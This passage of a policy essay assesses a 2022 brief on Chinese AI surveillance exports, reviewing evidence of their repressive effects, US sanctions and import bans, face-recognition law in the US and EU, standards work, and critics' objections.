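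Two other results support that reading. Purchases of Chinese weapons also follow unrest. When the same countries imported American surveillance AI in years of unrest, the index fell by 0.54 to 0.68 points, almost as much as with Chinese imports, although those estimates are less precise. If Chinese equipment were especially harmful, the declines with American imports should be smaller. In the paper's data, only one of 21 countries with above-median imports in times of unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with fewer imports. That is a difference of four countries, and it has the same problem of cause and effect.

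Carter and Carter come closer to measuring an effect. For each country that received a Huawei project, they used countries without one to predict how its digital repression would otherwise have developed. They checked that the prediction matched actual repression in the years before the project, and treated any later gap between the two as Huawei's effect. They measured repression using expert ratings of internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for online posts.

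In autocracies, filtering, shutdowns and monitoring increased by 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests by about 10 per cent. Neither other kinds of Chinese aid nor the general growth of internet access had this effect.

Carter and Carter report no clear or consistent effect in democracies. This finding is convincing for shutdowns and arrests, which if anything fell slightly, but less so for filtering. Among countries with projects worth at least $250,000, filtering rose half as much in democracies as in autocracies, and the increase in democracies was statistically significant. Their further tests suggest that democracies with active civil societies, working courts and free media are better protected.

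This study is the strongest evidence that Chinese technology can increase repression, but it covers only part of what Peterson and Hoffman discuss. About 90 per cent of the Huawei spending went on communications projects, and the outcomes all concern the internet, so the study offers little evidence about cameras or face recognition. The project data end in 2017. The method also cannot fully rule out that governments bought the networks because they were already planning a crackdown.

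Surveillance cameras from China come with other help, which makes their effect hard to isolate even in a good study. A police force might get cameras, training and a cooperation agreement from China within a few years, and any of them could have changed its behaviour. The Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), by Greitens, Rana Siu Inboden and Adam Klein, treats surveillance technology as one of several forms of Chinese support for political control. According to the Strauss Center, a 2026 paper that Greitens co-wrote found that China had signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 70 countries since 2006.

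Research inside China avoids some of this difficulty because counties under the same national government adopted digital surveillance at different times. Xu (2020) compared them and found that surveillance increased arrests of political activists and spending on public security, while spending on public goods fell. So the technology can make an authoritarian state more repressive when officials know how to use it and want to. Importing governments may lack the skill or the motive. *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape*, by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, lists 19 countries that have advanced surveillance tools but are not known to routinely use them illegally.

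*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, found only limited support for the idea that Chinese surveillance products reduce unrest, and suggests that they may increase it in the short term. This result doesn't contradict Carter and Carter's, because a government could arrest more of its critics without reducing the number of protests. The thesis also argues that most buyers have fairly benign motives.

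There is even less evidence on whether the technology reduces crime, which is the reason most buyers give for adopting it. In 2020 Greitens called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent". Studies by Beraja and colleagues and by Carter and Carter have since added to what is known about elections and online repression, but neither measures whether crime fell. Buyers therefore have little evidence beyond the suppliers' own success stories.

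Documents leaked online in September 2025 show more directly what one supplier, Geedge Networks, exports. The Chinese company sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, found evidence in the documents of exports to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The company's researchers were also exploring how large language models could combine people's locations, contacts and browsing into profiles of "harmful" individuals to anticipate what they might do next.

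These plans were ambitious, but Benson and Goldstein say that the systems' current capabilities are unclear. In 2024 the researchers complained of a shortage of advanced chips and turned to simpler methods. A sale to Ethiopia or Pakistan therefore doesn't mean that the police there can predict who will protest. The documents are also relevant to Peterson and Hoffman's concern about downstream data access, since equipment that monitors a country's internet traffic would be an obvious place for a backdoor. Benson and Goldstein consider this a real risk, but they found no evidence in the files that anyone in China was using the exported systems to collect foreign data.

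## The recommendations and what has become of them

By June 2022 the United States had restricted Chinese surveillance companies in several ways. The Commerce Department had put Hikvision and others on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply them with US technology. White House orders barred Americans from investing in some of the same companies, and customs officers could detain goods they suspected were made with forced labour. The State Department had also issued non-binding guidance in 2020 for companies thinking of exporting surveillance technology.

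Peterson and Hoffman call these steps "commendable" but doubt that they were working. The supply chains are too opaque for outsiders to tell whether companies on the Entity List have found substitutes for American chips. SenseTime writes most of its own software and depends less on hardware, so the controls hurt it less. Thousands of other surveillance companies were not on the list and could keep buying. The investment ban also had a gap because it named a SenseTime subsidiary but not the parent company.

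Uniview is an example of how a company left off the Entity List can gain from restrictions on other Chinese companies. In 2019 its chief executive, Zhang Pengguo, called those restrictions "an opportunity". According to IPVM, Uniview later told investors that its revenue in the Americas had grown 65 per cent in 2021. The Commerce Department did not add Uniview to the list until December 2024.

### The case for sanctioning Hikvision

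Peterson called for a much harsher measure in *The Case for Applying Global Magnitsky Sanctions Against Hikvision*, a June 2022 article for The National Interest that urged the Treasury to put Hikvision on its list of Specially Designated Nationals. No Chinese technology company had yet faced Global Magnitsky sanctions, which punish human rights abuse and corruption. They would freeze Hikvision's American assets, forbid Americans to trade with it or invest in it, and outlaw transactions that involve the US financial system.

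The argument rested on how much Hikvision had to lose. The Treasury had already used the same law to sanction Xinjiang's leaders, its police and a paramilitary body that runs many of the camps. Peterson judged those sanctions largely symbolic, because the officials may rarely have travelled to the United States or done business there, and the camps kept operating. But Hikvision earned 27 per cent of its revenue abroad. It had also won five Safe Cities projects in Xinjiang in 2017, worth $293 million, and had helped build the IJOP.

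Losing foreign sales would hurt Hikvision, but the Xinjiang police would keep their cameras and could go on paying in yuan. Peterson partly recognized this problem. She noted that other Chinese companies could replace Hikvision and recommended that Washington warn them that it might sanction them too. The sanctions would therefore work mainly as a threat to the rest of the industry.

A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions* (2022) had warned of a "profound escalation" with unpredictable consequences. Peterson answered such critics by pointing to the lack of meaningful progress in Xinjiang under milder measures. That lack of progress is a good reason to try something else, but it doesn't show that these sanctions would have succeeded.

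The two leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, a Republican and a Democrat, asked the Treasury to sanction Hikvision in March 2023, and by January 2024 it had refused, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Treasury Declined Request to Sanction Hikvision, Lawmakers Say* (2024). Representative Andy Barr, who called the Treasury's letter "troubling", had proposed a law that would require the administration to decide every year whether companies on the Entity List deserve full sanctions. There have been no reports since then that the Treasury has reversed its decision.

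### Import bans and the gaps in them

The United States has concentrated on keeping Chinese cameras out of its own market. Congress's defence law for 2019 barred federal agencies from using Hikvision and Dahua equipment. Even this ban proved hard to enforce. The Intercept (2021) found that several agencies, including branches of the military, had bought banned cameras from American resellers who claimed to comply.

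In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves communications equipment for sale, banned new models from Hikvision, Dahua and three other Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FCC extended the import ban to older models used for public safety, government buildings and critical infrastructure. Americans may keep the equipment they already own.

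Under rules that took effect on 13 October 2026, the commission can also refuse a device because it contains a part from a listed company. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, describes the first use of this power, against a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera. Hikvision has gone to court to argue that the commission can't withdraw approvals it has already given. The judges did not seem persuaded at the hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

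Some allies have also restricted Chinese surveillance technology. In late 2022, the British government told departments to stop installing Chinese cameras at sensitive sites, part of a first round of restrictions covered in The China Project's *U.S., U.K., and Australia hit Hikvision, Dahua, and other Chinese tech firms* (2022). In June 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business.

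All these bans protect the countries that impose them, and they are based more on national security than on human rights. Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, notes that the American list has grown from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology. The bans do not stop a city in Africa or Latin America from buying a Safe City platform, which was the brief's main concern. If they have any effect there, they may make Chinese companies more eager to sell.

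Police in China have kept buying from the same manufacturers. Kondi found in September 2026 that Hikvision and Uniview were still major suppliers to surveillance projects in the four regions the study covers. Police bureaus buy largely through domestic distributors, especially China's three biggest telecommunications companies. An American licence rule for Hikvision doesn't cover a Chinese telecoms company that buys Hikvision's cameras and installs them for the police.

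Peterson and Hoffman's doubts from 2022 have held up well. Kondi concludes that sanctions on named manufacturers become less effective as China's own industry grows, and recommends additional measures against distributors and end users. But foreign companies are still part of the supply chain, so controls on components can still have an effect. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for stricter checks on resellers and for cooperation with governments in Southeast Asia, where Chinese buyers acquire restricted technology through third parties.

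### Responsible use at home

The brief's first recommendation is that the United States and its allies prove they can use AI surveillance responsibly. Peterson had argued in 2020 that democracies would otherwise find it harder to criticise abuse elsewhere. The 2022 version adds that Congress should pass a law forbidding police to run face searches on people peacefully exercising their First Amendment rights, such as protesters, and requiring a warrant before a search in a criminal case. Agencies would also have to post notices where they use face recognition in public, and use algorithms whose workings people can explain.

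The warrant is the most practical of these ideas. Police with a picture of a robber could show a judge their evidence that the person in it committed the crime, and then search a database for the face. Warrants are much harder to apply to live cameras, which compare every passer-by with a watchlist before anyone suspects them of anything. Peterson and Hoffman treat public notices as a way to obtain "implicit consent", but someone who has to walk through a station to get to work can't really refuse. The demand for explainable algorithms is also hard to meet, because modern face recognition relies on neural networks whose internal measurements have no simple meaning. Publishing error rates and requiring police to have other evidence before an arrest would probably protect people better.

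Congress has not passed such a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports that some states and cities prohibit or restrict police use of face recognition. Legis1, summarising the service's work, says that federal agencies use the technology at scale with "no comprehensive legal framework". Two House bills come close to the brief's recommendation. *H.R. 4695* (2025) would regulate police use directly, requiring search logs, audits, tests for accuracy and bias, and notice.

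The other bill, from the Republicans Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert, is broader. According to Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches*, it would require a warrant based on probable cause for most government searches. Its exceptions, such as the one for things in plain view, would not allow the government to collect or analyse people's faces without a warrant or their informed consent. People could sue officials who broke the rule. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

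Meanwhile, the federal government has moved in the opposite direction. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use an app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces across the country. In a January 2026 lawsuit cited in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, Illinois and Chicago said that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times in the field. According to an internal document, people can't decline a scan, and the government keeps the images for 15 years, even those of citizens. The Department of Homeland Security says that strict limits and formal privacy oversight apply.

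The app performs face identification, since it returns possible matches for a face, though officials speak of "verifying" identity. It went into use while still in beta testing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*. CBP offered local police a similar app until December 2025, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* records another for local officers who work with ICE.

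Democrats in Congress have proposed two bills. One would restrict Mobile Fortify to ports of entry and require the deletion of its photographs of US citizens, according to 404 Media's *New Legislation Would Rein In ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The other, the *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026), would ban both agencies from using face recognition, but its last recorded step in the House was referral to a subcommittee in February 2026.

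The European Union has done more. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live face identification in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious cases. To use an exception, police need approval from a court or an independent authority, and national law must allow the practice. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Police may apply for approval up to 48 hours after they start, and they need none for a first attempt to identify a suspect. These rules fall short of the warrant requirement the brief recommends. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

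The Act doesn't apply to national security work or stop a European company from exporting a system it could not legally sell at home. The export gap is serious for anyone worried about the spread of surveillance. Peterson and Hoffman also noticed in 2022 that the EU was discussing limits on face recognition while preparing to share millions of images of faces among police forces through a scheme called Prüm II.

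### Standards, data and research

The second recommendation, for rival face-recognition standards at the ITU, also dates from Peterson's 2020 paper. The State Department would gather technical experts, for instance from the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and specialists, and turn their advice into proposals. A good standard could require a system to log every search and report its error rate, but it could not make a government get a judge's approval before searching. A UN text on how to build face-recognition systems might also encourage countries to buy them. The ITU had already dropped the Chinese draft, so the proposals would have faced less competition than Peterson and Hoffman believed.

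The institutions they hoped to use have since changed. In July 2024, the Global Partnership's members merged its work with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Partnership keeps its name and its access to experts, but it never had the power to set ITU standards.

Peterson and Hoffman also wanted the United States to align its approach to surveillance exports with Europe's through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024, the last before Donald Trump returned to office. The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the United States launched with Australia, Denmark and Norway in 2021, produced a code of conduct in March 2023. By endorsing it, more than 20 governments committed to considering human rights when they license surveillance exports. The code is voluntary, and each government still licenses exports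 under its own law.

The third recommendation, for joint rules on data transfers, was mostly new in 2022, although Peterson had already proposed a public record of companies that contribute to abuses. It calls for democracies to identify the companies and researchers closest to coercive surveillance and reduce their own exposure to them. The United States has done part of this alone. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred or restricted deals that would give China access to the biometric data of more than 1,000 Americans, and the FCC's rule on components removes some Chinese companies from the supply chain.

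These rules do not protect the customers of an Indonesian bank. A joint system could protect them only if Indonesia took part, and the brief mentions only "like-minded countries". Even those countries would find it hard to agree, because European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States over concerns about American surveillance.

The fourth recommendation, to subsidise standards work, was also new. Peterson and Hoffman estimate that taking part costs $300,000 a year per engineer in work and travel. They cite a consultation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which 12 of the 15 industry groups that replied wanted the government to subsidise companies' participation. This is weak evidence of need, because those groups' members would receive the money. In 2024 NIST awarded $15 million for a national centre to support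 American work on standards. At $300,000 each, that would cover 50 engineers for one year if the centre spent it all on them.

Subsidies would bring more American engineers to the meetings, but they would still represent their employers, and the proposal would not require subsidised companies to defend privacy. A smaller proposal from Peterson and Hoffman comes closer to doing that. They suggest that NIST exclude companies whose technology is used to abuse human rights from its voluntary face recognition tests. A good score helps a company sell its software, so exclusion would put it at a disadvantage, but outsiders would also learn less about how well the software works.

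The fifth recommendation is public funding for software that hides faces automatically. A camera system would blur or scramble every face in a crowd, and police would reveal only those they needed for an investigation. In 2020 Peterson also wanted funding for clothing and other techniques that defeat cameras. The 2022 version drops this and still lets police identify people, which makes it easier for a government to accept.

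To find one suspect in an anonymised crowd, software still has to compare every face with the suspect's, so privacy depends on whether the system discards the faces that don't match and on who can unlock the faces it keeps. Hiding faces also protects people less than it did in 2022, because Hikvision's equipment can now search footage by a description of someone's clothes. European companies already sell similar products to comply with EU data protection law, so the technology is not the main obstacle. American police have little legal reason to buy a system that limits what they can see, and a warrant law would give them one.

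Peterson and Hoffman ask civil society groups to help communities debate police surveillance, to research and expose abuses, and to take part in setting standards. The first two are well under way. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, has endorsed the bill to ban face recognition at ICE and CBP, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project names Hikvision in its *Surveillance Tech Series* and calls for comprehensive sanctions. But some campaigners reject the brief's premise that responsible use is possible. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation calls government face surveillance "fundamentally harmful", even under strict rules and with perfect accuracy (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). Taking part in setting standards is the hardest of the three, because the ITU doesn't let the public read its drafts.

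### Jili's objection

Jili (2026) argues in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that Washington misunderstands the governments that buy Chinese technology. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America see American warnings as geopolitically motivated, because Western companies and security agencies have long been part of the same trade. Most of them want to choose suppliers according to their own needs rather than side with the United States or China, and they often choose Chinese systems because these are affordable and quick to install. An Atlantic Council paper similarly argues that the United States can't slow the spread of surveillance tools in Africa without addressing local priorities.

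Kenya is Jili's main example. In 2013 the militant group Al-Shabaab killed dozens of people at Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall, exposing failures in the country's security systems. The government turned to Huawei's Safe City platform, financed by a cheap loan from China's Eximbank. The system let the government show a frightened public that it was acting, but the hurried loan weakened competition and transparency and left Kenya more dependent on Chinese technology and finance. Jili doesn't excuse this, and accepts that the systems carry risks.

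Peterson and Hoffman are harder to accuse of hypocrisy than most American critics of China, because they name French, German and Israeli companies whose technology was used for repression, and their first recommendation is that democracies restrain themselves. If the United States had followed that recommendation, American diplomats could have answered the accusation by pointing to their own country's conduct, but Mobile Fortify makes that much harder.

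The brief's answer to Jili's point about demand is weaker. Peterson and Hoffman use "viable alternative model" to mean better laws, standards and privacy software, whereas Huawei's offer in Kenya combined equipment with a loan, installation, training and maintenance. They also propose that campaigners talk to local leaders about lock-in and sovereignty, which does address buyers but mainly gives them another warning. A government under pressure to act after an attack like Westgate would need an offer it could afford and sign within months, and none of the eight recommendations would provide one.
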